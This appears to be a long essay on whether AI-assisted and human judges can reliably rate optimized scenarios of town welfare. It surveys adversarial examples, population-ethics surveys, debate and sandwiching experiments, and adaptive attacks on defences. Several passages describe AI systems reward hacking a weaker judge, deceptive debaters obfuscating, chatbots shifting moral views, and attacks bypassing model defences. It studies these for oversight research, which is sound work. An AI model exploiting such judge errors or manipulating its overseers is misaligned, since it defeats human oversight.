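Armstrong's main remedy is to search less. In the discussion of his argument, he supposed that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. The search draws N worlds at random and keeps the one that inspectors rank highest. Any deceptive world in the sample will come first. If there are none, an acceptable world will come first, provided the sample contains one. For something with frequency p, the chance of drawing at least one is about 1 − e^(−pN), which gives these results:

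| Worlds drawn | Chance of an acceptable world | Chance of a deceptive world |
|---|---|---|
| 10^99 | 10% | 1 in 10^21 |
| 10^101 | 99.995% | 1 in 10^19 |
| 10^102 | practically certain | 1 in 10^18 |
| 10^120 | practically certain | 63% |
| 10^121 | practically certain | 99.995% |

Armstrong suggested drawing 10^101 or 10^102 worlds, which is enough to find an acceptable one but far too few to find a deceptive one. The safe range is this wide only because he assumed deceptive worlds are 10^20 times rarer than acceptable ones. If the two were equally common, any search large enough that we could be confident of finding an acceptable world would almost certainly find a deceptive one too.

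Nobody knows the real frequencies, and no computer could draw 10^101 worlds. The council's program relies on rewriting rather than random drawing, so it may reach a rare deceptive town much sooner. The numbers show that a bigger search can be worse, but the council can't use them to decide where to stop.

One commenter suggested taking the first world that passes inspection. On Armstrong's figures, the chance that this world is deceptive is about 1 in 10^20, however long the search takes, and he agreed that this was better than his own proposal. Armstrong also suggested searching only the worlds that real decisions could produce. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 2^25 possible futures, or about 33.6 million. If the decisions are important, some of these futures will probably be acceptable, and few are likely to be deceptive unless a decision hands control to a system that seeks the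 inspectors' approval. The council could easily do this by having the judge rate the outcomes of 25 real planning decisions instead of anything the program can write.

Another commenter doubted that searching harder for approval makes the result worse. Suppose a thousand towns all look acceptable and their true quality averages 70. If appeal is unrelated to quality among them, the most appealing town will also have a quality of 70 on average. The inspectors are trying to track quality, so more appealing towns should, if anything, be better. The most appealing town is probably not the best, but it doesn't follow that it is worse than a random pick.

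Armstrong replied that the proportions don't matter, because a single deceptive world in the sample would rank first. The commenter found this clarifying but still saw no reason why highly appealing worlds should tend to be bad. One of Armstrong's thought experiments gives a better answer. One superintelligence looks after independent, happy people, and another controls human-like puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. If a human observer scores both worlds on a scale that both AIs know, the puppet world will probably score higher, because real people sometimes have bad days that lower their world's score.

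The commenter seems right that optimization doesn't always make things worse, and Armstrong seems right about cases where looking good and being good compete for the same effort. To find out which applies to its own towns, the council could take those that the judge rates above 90 and see whether careful independent ratings rise or fall as the judge's ratings go from 90 to 99. This test would miss any error that the independent raters share with the judge.

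### Wei Dai's argument about human values

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system err, such as a photograph of a panda altered slightly so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that human values probably have adversarial examples too. Machine-learning systems often fail on such inputs and in conditions unlike those of their training. People's values also formed in a limited range of conditions, and there seems to be no reason to expect them to be an exception. Wei Dai suspects that people judge sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and judge badly nearly everywhere around it.

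If people cannot judge an optimized world, even a well-meaning AI could do harm. It might give people so much power so quickly that their values no longer apply, or offer them something far more addictive than social media. Searching for what people like most could in effect be a search for adversarial examples. Other AIs might manipulate people deliberately, and Wei Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage. It is easy to measure whether someone has been persuaded, but hard to train an AI to distinguish manipulation from useful argument.

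One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and often know when they aren't competent to judge. Their intuitions might be terrible in strange conditions, but explicit reasoning has worked well far from the conditions in which humans evolved. Image classifiers, by contrast, fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on. Wei Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But he said both can err in the same direction, especially when people want to believe something, and human persuaders can already get past this check, as they do in cults. He thought enough time and friendly discussion would plausibly lead to correct judgments, though perhaps only for a small fraction of people.

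Another participant asked how people's values could be mistaken if those values are the standard, and expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Wei Dai answered that a value someone learned as a child, or can justify well, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He thinks a random extrapolation to alien situations is more like the second kind of value. He also conceded that people may be unable to picture a truly alien situation at all, which would leave them with nothing to evaluate.

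The council needs its residents to recognize their mistakes before it builds the town. Recognition can come too late, as when a gambler sees the mistake only after losing the house. A further objection overlooks this timing. It holds that the problem has no solution if people can never recognize the cases they misjudge, and that if they can, those cases reveal no error in their complete values.

Wei Dai made a related point in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay about adversarial examples. Developers make image classifiers more robust by training them on altered pictures, assuming that a small alteration doesn't change what a picture shows. They can't assume this about welfare, because one extra sentence in a town's description, about engineers changing what the residents want, might lower its correct rating from 95 to 15. Developers could ask people to rate each new case,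 but this would be slow, and unsafe if adversarial examples can fool people too.

A reply to that comment was that people handle new domains by reflecting, running deliberate experiments, and using language to pass on what they learn, rather than by instinct. This is a good answer for the four-day week, which a town can try for a year. It is less reassuring for the altered town, because anyone who tries the alteration may end up with different values.

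### Pictures that mislead people

Some of the most direct evidence that adversarial examples can fool people comes from vision. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each. They had altered some of the photographs to make ten image classifiers mislabel them, for example by mistaking a cat for a dog. People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals or on controls that had the same alteration applied upside down. When neither of the two available answers was right, people tended to choose the one that the alteration was designed to produce.

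With unlimited time, people generally recognized the animal correctly, so the researchers could tell that the hurried viewers were wrong. Elsayed and colleagues point out that showing that unhurried people can be fooled will require a better source of truth than people's own labels. The council has the same problem. It can use a panel's considered verdict to show that a hasty one was mistaken, but it has nothing equally good to check the considered verdict against.

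*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two slightly different alterations of one photograph and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. They agreed with the classifiers only a few percentage points more often than chance. The effect was reliable, but the pictures were nearly identical, so even a slight influence could change which one a person chose.

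Other work suggested that people and machines rarely make the same mistakes. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that people agreed only weakly with classifiers on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for details such as the choice of images and the answers people could choose from.

But Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much stronger effects when they altered images using classifiers trained to resist small changes, which respond to images more as people do. No alteration was larger than 30 on a measure by which two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of that size don't affect what people see. After the alterations, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal.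 When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations designed with an ordinary classifier had almost no effect.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats this result as encouraging because it suggests that models can learn to see what people see. Wei Dai cites it as evidence that people are not fully robust. Both readings are reasonable, but together they pose a problem for the council. As a judge becomes more like its panel, a scenario that fools the judge becomes more likely to fool the panel too, so improving the judge's agreement with people could make its remaining errors harder for people to catch.

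These experiments bear only indirectly on welfare. In the study by Gaziv and colleagues, 119 people saw each picture for less than a second and couldn't ask any questions. It is also unclear whether they were mistaken, since a picture of a dog that everyone now sees as a cat is arguably a picture of a cat. The results show that a search guided by a good model of people can find cases that are close to ordinary ones but that people respond to in surprising ways. They provide little evidence about whether such a search would also mislead people who had spent a weekend carefully discussing the case.

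### The experience machine in reverse

Nozick's experience machine is closer to the council's problem because it asks about a whole life. He took people's reluctance to plug in as a sign that they value contact with reality. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by telling participants that they were already living in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. If people mainly valued reality, most should have wanted to unplug. Their answers suggested that they were reluctant to abandon the life they knew, whether or not it was real. Dan Weijers's 2014 experiments also pointed to this status quo bias, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard mentions risk aversion as another possible influence.

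The interpretation is disputed. Basil Smith objected that someone who leaves the machine loses their existing relationships, so a wish to stay may reflect attachment to particular people rather than a bias. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also discusses failures of imagination and the objection that experts' judgments deserve more weight than those of ordinary respondents. Philosophers' susceptibility to order effects weakens that last objection.

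The council could run a similar reversal by describing people who have always wanted only porridge, warmth and a background hum, and asking whether engineers should make them want friendship and knowledge. If residents oppose the change in both directions, status quo bias probably explains part of their low rating of the altered town. If they oppose only the change toward porridge, the rating looks more like a judgment about welfare. For the 300-year town, the council could describe people who have always lived that long and ask about a plan to cut their lives to 80 years.

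Even so, deciding whether to switch lives is different from rating them. People might stay in a machine out of loyalty to friends and still think that life outside is better. The machine experiments are therefore good evidence that a refusal to switch can be a misleading sign of which life people think is better, but weaker evidence that people can't compare the two.

### Judging billions of lives

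People can have trouble judging a scenario because of its size, even when every person in it is easy to describe. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people compare populations. In one, participants chose between civilizations whose members were all equally happy. On average, they preferred a civilization of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but preferred one of 1 billion to one of 10 billion. The researchers had told participants that resources and overcrowding would not be a problem, though some mentioned overcrowding anyway.

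In another experiment, participants compared a population of 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 with one of 6,000 people at a level of 40. Total happiness is 240,000 in both, but only 47% of participants recognized that the totals were equal. Most preferred the smaller, happier population. Participants who got the calculations right also showed this preference, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain it.

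The most troubling result came from a comparison of two miserable populations. One had 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, and the other had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, participants preferred the larger population, which has higher average welfare (−95) but contains a thousand more terrible lives. Yet when asked in general terms, they thought it bad to add unhappy people, even people less unhappy than the existing average.

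Telling participants to reflect changed their answers somewhat. On a scale from 1 (only the average matters) to 7 (only the total matters), their mean answer rose from 3.33 to 3.91 for happy populations. It also rose from 2.73 to 3.03 for unhappy populations, but that could easily be chance. The wording of the question may matter more than reflection. In the main experiments, participants wanted about 1.5 to 3 happy people for each unhappy one before they considered a population worth having. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites another survey by Caviola and colleagues, which asked what ratio of happy to unhappy people would make participants willing to push a button to create a new world. The average answer was roughly 100 to 1. The Center is an advocacy group with an interest in the larger ratio,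 but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

These findings matter a great deal if the council compares towns of different sizes, but much less if it wants to know how well one resident's life is going. They also combine two of the failures described earlier, since some participants didn't grasp the totals and others understood them but still seemed to hold conflicting values.

### What a judge could do without a verdict

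A judge could decline to rate a town that people can't judge. A judge that always declined would never overrate a town, so the council should expect the judge to decline mostly where residents' ratings are close to guesswork or keep changing, and rarely elsewhere. Suppose residents reach no stable verdict on 200 of the 1,000 highest-rated towns. The judge declines to rate 190 of these, along with 60 of the other 800. Only 10 of the 750 towns it rates lack a stable verdict from residents, but if one of those 10 has the highest rating, the program will return it. The important evidence is therefore whether a determined search can find a town that the judge rates highly but should have declined to rate.

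Abstaining also has a drawback. If the council rejects every unrated plan, it favors the town as it is, which is the same bias that the reversed experience machine seems to reveal. That may be acceptable if it avoids the porridge, but it is much harder to accept if the council also turns down 300 years of good health because nobody felt able to rate it.

Reporting disagreement makes more sense when residents understand a town but their values differ. The judge might predict that 45% of residents will settle on ratings below 20 and 50% on ratings above 80. A held-out panel can test this prediction by rating the town after reflection. The prediction is more useful if residents keep their views a month later and under different briefings. Caviola and colleagues found a milder division. When they specified that happiness and suffering were equally intense, the average participant wanted about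 61% of people to be happy, but 37% of participants thought 50% or 51% was enough.

Reporting that the residents disagree would be misleading if they were only guessing, since people who had skimmed a 3-million-page history might also give widely varying ratings without holding any real view of the town. The search also still needs one score for each town, and the program will look for towns that do well under whatever rule the council uses to combine the camps' ratings.

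The judge could instead find a principle that explains people's clear verdicts and extend it to the unclear case. To test this, the council could have the judge learn from easy cases and then predict verdicts on harder ones that careful residents can still judge. Success would be some evidence that the principle holds slightly beyond the cases it was learned from. But rival principles that fit the known cases equally well may disagree about the new one. For a town whose population never changes, maximizing average welfare and maximizing total welfare always give the same ranking, so verdicts about such towns cannot show which principle to extend. The two principles disagree when the council compares 4,000 people with a welfare of 60 to 7,000 people with a welfare of 40. The first town has the higher average, and the second has the higher total, 280,000 against 240,000.

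Extending a principle is most promising where size is the only obstacle. If residents can judge each life in the 300-year town and agree on how to combine those judgments, an AI could do the combining. In the altered town, any principle precise enough to give a rating would probably take one side of the dispute over contentment, so the judge should report that dispute. If the program selected a description for its charm, the judge should wait for facts that the program didn't choose. An AI assistant might help residents find those facts, or get through the 3 million pages, if they have a way to tell when it is misleading them.

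## Judging with the help of AI systems

Suppose each resident on the council's panel gets an AI assistant that can search all 3 million pages of the town's 300-year history and argue about what it finds. If the assistants work well, the council may again have a human verdict to compare with the judge's rating. Researchers call this scalable oversight, meaning methods that help weaker judges evaluate work or claims they could not evaluate unaided. Most of these methods rely on the hope that people can check claims they could never have worked out themselves.

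### Debating the altered town

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AIs argue opposite sides of a question while a person, or a weaker AI, decides who is right. For the altered town, a debate could go like this:

1. The council asks whether the judge's 97 is about right or much too high.
2. It assigns one AI to defend the 97 and another to criticize it, and gives both of them the town's full records.
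3. Each AI writes a short opening argument without seeing the other's.
4. For two more rounds, each AI reads what the other has written and replies.
5. A resident reads the exchange, looks up the passages that the AIs quote, and picks a winner.

Developers can also train AIs on such debates by rewarding the winner. The premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so telling the truth should be the best way to win.

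The critic can easily start by quoting the passage where engineers change what people want. The resident can look it up, and a panel that would have rated the town 95 now knows about the porridge. The defender can't deny this, but it can reply that everyone in the town is content. The critic says these people have lost their friends, and the defender says nobody misses those friends. All of these statements are true, so neither AI has a lie to expose, and the resident now faces the dispute between desire theorists and objective-list theorists.

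The critic also needs the records. If it sees only the description that the council's program selected, it can point out that the description leaves out what people want, but it can't tell the resident about the porridge.

Critique is a simpler method. One AI lists the faults in a rating or a description, a person checks them, and nobody argues back. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes made flaws up. An invented flaw does little harm if the resident can look it up. For example, if a critic falsely says the town has no running water, the resident can check one page of the records.

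### Splitting a town into single lives

A debate about the 300-year town would cover 10,000 lives, so the AIs need to split the question. Suppose one AI claims that the residents' average welfare is 85. It divides the town into ten districts of 1,000 people and rates each one, and the ratings have to average 85. A second AI picks the district whose rating looks most inflated, and the first AI divides that district into ten groups of 100. After two more divisions, they are arguing about a single resident, whose 300-page history a person can read in a day.

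This works because at least one number in a set must be as high as the set's average. If the rating of 85 is 20 points too high, the errors in the ten district ratings average 20, so at least one district's rating is too high by 20 or more. The same is true at each later division, so a second AI that knows the true ratings can always lead the reader to one life that the first AI has overrated by at least 20 points. The reader then needs to read only 300 pages to expose an error in a claim about 3 million pages.

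But the second AI may not know where the error is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain how a dishonest debater can exploit this. With little computation, it can produce an argument that an honest opponent can defeat only by solving a problem too hard for any practical computer. They propose a form of debate in which the honest side can win using about as much computation as its opponent, if certain stability assumptions hold (roughly, that tiny differences in the answers to parts of the question don't change the overall answer).

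In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the second debater only has to pick parts that matter enough to the overall answer, without having to know which parts are wrong. The paper also proves a limit on debates that split questions this way when debaters can put questions to human judgment but can't see how it works inside. The limit depends on fractional block sensitivity, roughly the number of separate sets of answers to the smaller questions that could each overturn the overall answer. The larger this number, the harder the question is to debate efficiently.

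Some questions about the town are therefore much easier than others. The average rating is easy to estimate because a few wrong ratings barely change it. If ratings of lives have a standard deviation of 20, reading 100 random lives will usually give the average to within 4 points. It is harder to tell whether anyone in the town is living in agony, because any one of 10,000 lives could change the answer. If ten residents are locked in a cellar, a random sample of 100 lives will miss all of them about 90% of the time. A critic can point to the cellar if it has information about it, but otherwise it is little better than the random sample.

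Splitting the case by resident does not help the council judge the altered town. Each resident's history describes a contented person who wants porridge, so the council would have the same dispute 10,000 times.

Splitting also does not remove errors that every reader makes, such as underestimating the effect of loneliness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about using AI systems to do safety research. It argues that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

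### Scoring assisted people against experts

It is hard to tell whether help from an AI works on questions that nobody can answer. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed testing it on questions that some people can answer. In this design, called sandwiching, the AI's ability falls between that of non-experts, who know less about the subject than it does, and experts, who can still tell when it is wrong. The non-experts use the AI to answer questions without seeing the experts' answers, and the researchers then compare their answers with the experts'. A method that works in a field with experts, such as surgery, might also work on questions for which there are no experts.

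In an early test by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who chatted with a language model did better than either the model alone or unaided people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this gain. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's, a strategy that stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

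Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, and the AI's answer was right on three of them. After talking with the AI, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Some participants first read an argument for each side. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

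In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They knew the AI was usually right but not always. Half also received a list of research questions, which the AI had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Both groups showed confirmation bias, in that their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Ten people who worked without any AI help also scored 73%. The models were from 2023, and experts thought well under half of the AI's research questions would help, so a current assistant might do better. But the confirmation bias came from the people, and a better assistant won't necessarily remove it.

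A welfare version of sandwiching would need residents, an assistant that knows more than they do but makes mistakes, and someone whose ratings the council can treat as correct. For some scenarios that person exists. People who live with a disability can correct healthy people's guesses about it, and people in a town that has tried a four-day week can report how it went. For the altered town, no one can provide those ratings, because philosophers who know all the arguments still disagree about it, including about what the altered residents' own approval shows.

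The council could get around some of this by putting the bottom layer at a disadvantage. It could give one group of residents a full day with a life history and another group ten minutes with an AI assistant. If the two groups reach about the same rating, the assistant has made up for the lack of time. The council could also put a decisive fact on page 212 of the history and count how many people find it. These would be good tests of whether help can overcome missing facts and length. But the comparison treats the unhurried group as the expert, so it can't reveal when that group is wrong.

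### Debates about facts

Two experiments compared AI debate to advice from a single AI that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had 507 people judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger flight. About half of them began with a false belief about the topic, so accuracy could start below the 50% that guessing would give.

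| Claims about | Debate, before → after | Single adviser, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but the single adviser didn't. In the COVID-19 study, people who started with the right answer ended up wrong about half the time when an adviser argued for a false one. But it is easy for debate to do better than an adviser that is wrong half the time. When Recchia and colleagues used an AI that was right three times out of four, showing people both sides did not clearly help overall. The 57.6% figure is also not far above guessing.

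Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by grouping people who had read a debate and weighting their votes by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. This suggests that the council should collect its residents' ratings separately after each debate.

The council's program goes through a million descriptions, far more than residents could debate, so a weaker AI might have to decide most debates. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. The weaker model's score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In three of five pairings of models, it scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only from the proposer, and in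 the other two debate made no difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

Two conditions seemed to separate the pairings. The critic had to be better than the deciding model at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the deciding model had to check what the critic said. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, the council could easily check both conditions by testing whether the critic finds known errors that residents miss and whether residents look up the passages it cites.

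Help may also become less effective as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one model tries to catch or resist another. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger model had a 400-point lead in general ability:

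| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Deciding a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a war game | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the lead grows. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is barely better than the 50% expected from a coin flip. These figures already allow for oversight in several steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each work 90% of the time would all work only 59% of the time.

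One hopeful result was that stronger deciding models did better, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling them. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions didn't get harder, so the stronger deciding models may just have known more of the answers.

All these experiments used questions with checkable answers, because the researchers could not otherwise have measured accuracy. They are decent evidence that a second, opposing AI can help people get facts right, but much weaker evidence about ratings of welfare.

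### Checking an AI with an AI

Suppose residents rate a town 95 with help from AI systems, and the judge rates it 97. To conclude that the judge is right, the council has to assume that the helpers don't share the judge's errors, that the honest side tends to win arguments, and that argument can settle the question.

The strength of a panel's agreement as evidence depends heavily on whether its AI assistant is independent of the judge. Suppose an unaided panel would agree with the judge on 90% of the towns the judge rates correctly and 20% of those it overrates. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 90/20, or 4.5. Suppose instead that the assistant is a copy of the judge, and that the panel adopts the assistant's rating 80% of the time and otherwise judges as it would unaided. The panel will then agree with the judge on 98% of the correctly rated towns and 84% of the overrated ones, a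 ratio of about 1.17. Agreement is more common in this case but provides almost no evidence that the judge's ratings are correct.

Something similar happened in an experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), where 410 people labeled excerpts from community conversations by theme. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked alone, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The same labels scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had first seen GPT-4's suggestions. Some of this rise may come from real improvement in the people's labels, because the suggestions could have drawn attention to themes they had missed. But the researchers had no way to tell whether it did, and a council that tested its judge this way would have the same problem.

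The natural fix is to use an assistant from another developer and not show it the judge's rating, which should help somewhat. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI models discuss debates. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models, but lowered it slightly in panels of seven copies of one model. In those panels, copies in the minority switched answers more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the benefit may not have come from the models alone. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems often share training data and methods. Models from different companies also made similar errors when they predicted how appropriate people would find everyday behavior.

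A better reply is that some help doesn't depend on trusting the assistant. If an assistant quotes the page where engineers alter the residents, the text is the same no matter who found it, even if the assistant is a copy of the judge. Looking things up protects residents against false claims but not against omissions, because an assistant that doesn't treat altered desires as a problem may never quote that page.

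### Whether the honest side wins

Debate also has to work when AIs are trained hard to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to write solutions to math problems that a weaker model would accept. Without a critic, the weaker model's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse, much as a search for high ratings finds a judge's errors. The researchers then trained the same model to play a critic as well, and rewarded it for persuading the weaker model that a solution was wrong. With the critic, the weaker model's accuracy stayed about the same throughout training. The solutions reached a best accuracy of 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers.

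But this worked only after they limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the weaker model favored long arguments. A 150-word limit prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated points. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the players, debate training probably teaches them to exploit the decider.

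The researchers noticed the problem and fixed it, as defenders of debate can fairly point out, but they were working on questions with known answers. If a critic of the four-day week learned to win by telling sad stories about shopkeepers, the council would see only that the critic was winning, which it would also see if the plan were bad.

### Questions that argument may not settle

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI debate improves people's judgments about morality or welfare. In the closest one, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, and another AI picked the winners. The questions had no right answers, so the study couldn't measure accuracy, but it found that models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favored before the debate.

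The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It is less reassuring for the council, because if AIs argue best for what they already believe, a debate will tend to favor the debaters' beliefs. Two debaters that both think contentment is all that matters will probably make a stronger case for the altered town than against it, whichever of them has to criticize it. The models also tended to choose the side that suited a description of the decider over the side they had favored earlier, so a debater that can choose its side may tell residents what they want to hear.

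Other experiments show that AI can change people's moral views, but they don't show that it improves them. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. High ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on average, and low ones rose from 3.19 to 4.44. Both changes remained two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had avoided moral topics.

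The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled out this explanation, though a study that assigned the direction at random would be more convincing. If the effect is real, it is a bad sign for the council, because the same method moved ratings both up and down. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice about sacrificing one person to save five influenced people even when it came without reasons.

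Some evidence points the other way. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), 217 students discussed a dilemma about a driverless car in groups of three, some with an AI teammate. The AI changed the discussion, but changes in the students' final decisions depended mostly on their initial positions. Debate may also be safer than a single chatbot because the two sides argue for opposite conclusions. But if one AI is more persuasive, its side will still gain support for reasons unrelated to welfare.

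The best argument for debating values is that people who seem to disagree about values often disagree about facts too. A resident may rate the altered town 15 because she assumes the people there are secretly miserable. If a debate convinces her that they aren't, she may raise her rating to 40 or keep it at 15 because of the lost friendships. Either way, the council learns more about what she values. It would be a mistake to keep the debate going until everyone agrees and then treat the agreement as the answer.

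### Where help works and where it may do harm

AI help has the best record when the people judging lack relevant facts. Elasky and colleagues note that earlier experiments found clear benefits from debate when the debaters could read a text that the decider couldn't, and smaller benefits when the decider could read it too. The first case closely resembles the situation of a panel that hasn't heard about the porridge. AI help is also promising when there are too many lives to review, at least for questions about averages, where residents can check randomly chosen lives themselves.

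When the program has selected a description for its charm, an AI assistant could make people's judgments better or worse. It helps if the assistant chooses its own facts from the records. But if the program has access to the debate results, it may select bad towns whose problems the critic also misses. Suppose the critic finds the decisive fact in 99 of every 100 bad towns. If the program tries 1,000 bad towns, about ten will get past the critic, and the program may well return one of those. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar effect when developers optimize AI research for human approval: the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

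AI help seems most likely to do harm when values conflict, because it can make a disagreement disappear without resolving it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny example. Four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people can't establish much, but if the same thing happened on the council's panel, residents who would otherwise have split between 5 and 95 might all end up near 50, and the council could easily mistake their agreement for progress.

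The council can check for this by dividing its residents at random into three panels. One rates the towns without help, and the other two use assistants from different developers. If the unaided panel gives the altered town 95, while both assisted panels give it about 15 and residents in both cite the page about the engineers, the assistants have probably supplied a fact that the unaided panel lacked. If the assisted panels know the same facts but one gives the town 80 and the other 30, the ratings mostly reflect which assistant each panel had, and neither rating is a sound standard for the judge.

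## Attackers who had no part in building the judge

With a sound standard, the council still has to find the towns the judge overrates. The judge's developers are badly placed to do this, because they have already fixed the faults they thought of. If altered desires never occurred to them, their tests will probably miss them. The council should give the job to attackers, people or programs that search for scenarios the judge overrates. These attackers should be held-out, meaning they had no part in building or tuning the judge. They should also be adaptive, meaning they know how the judge and its defences work and design their search around them.

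### Defences that passed their authors' tests

The best evidence for both requirements comes from attacks on image classifiers. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier by slightly changing a photograph usually computes a gradient, which shows how altering each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker then adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error most, and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times.

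By 2018, researchers had proposed many defences that seemed to stop this attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless to the usual attack, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient, but the classifier still made the same kinds of mistakes. By approximating the missing gradients and averaging over the randomness, Athalye and colleagues broke six of these defences completely and one partly. A defence that trained the classifier on altered photographs did better. It still labelled 47% of photographs correctly under attack, which was consistent with the original claims about it.

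Rounding could hide a welfare judge's errors in a similar way. Suppose its developers round every rating to the nearest multiple of 20. Changing one sentence at a time will then usually leave the rating unchanged, so a program that searches this way may get stuck. But the altered town's rating now rounds to 100, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can make bigger changes or search against a copy of the judge that doesn't round.

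In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advised anyone who had built a defence to try as hard as possible to break it. They considered tests with attacks designed for other defences to be of very limited use. Researchers largely took this advice, and the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

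In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, even though nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the developers' own. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, and no single attack would have worked on all thirteen.

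The pattern also holds for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them over 90% of the time. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The council needs attackers who are both independent and skilled, because this history doesn't show that independence is enough. Tramèr and colleagues were also specialists in breaking defences, and inexperienced outsiders might have done worse than the defences' own designers.

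### Setting up the attack

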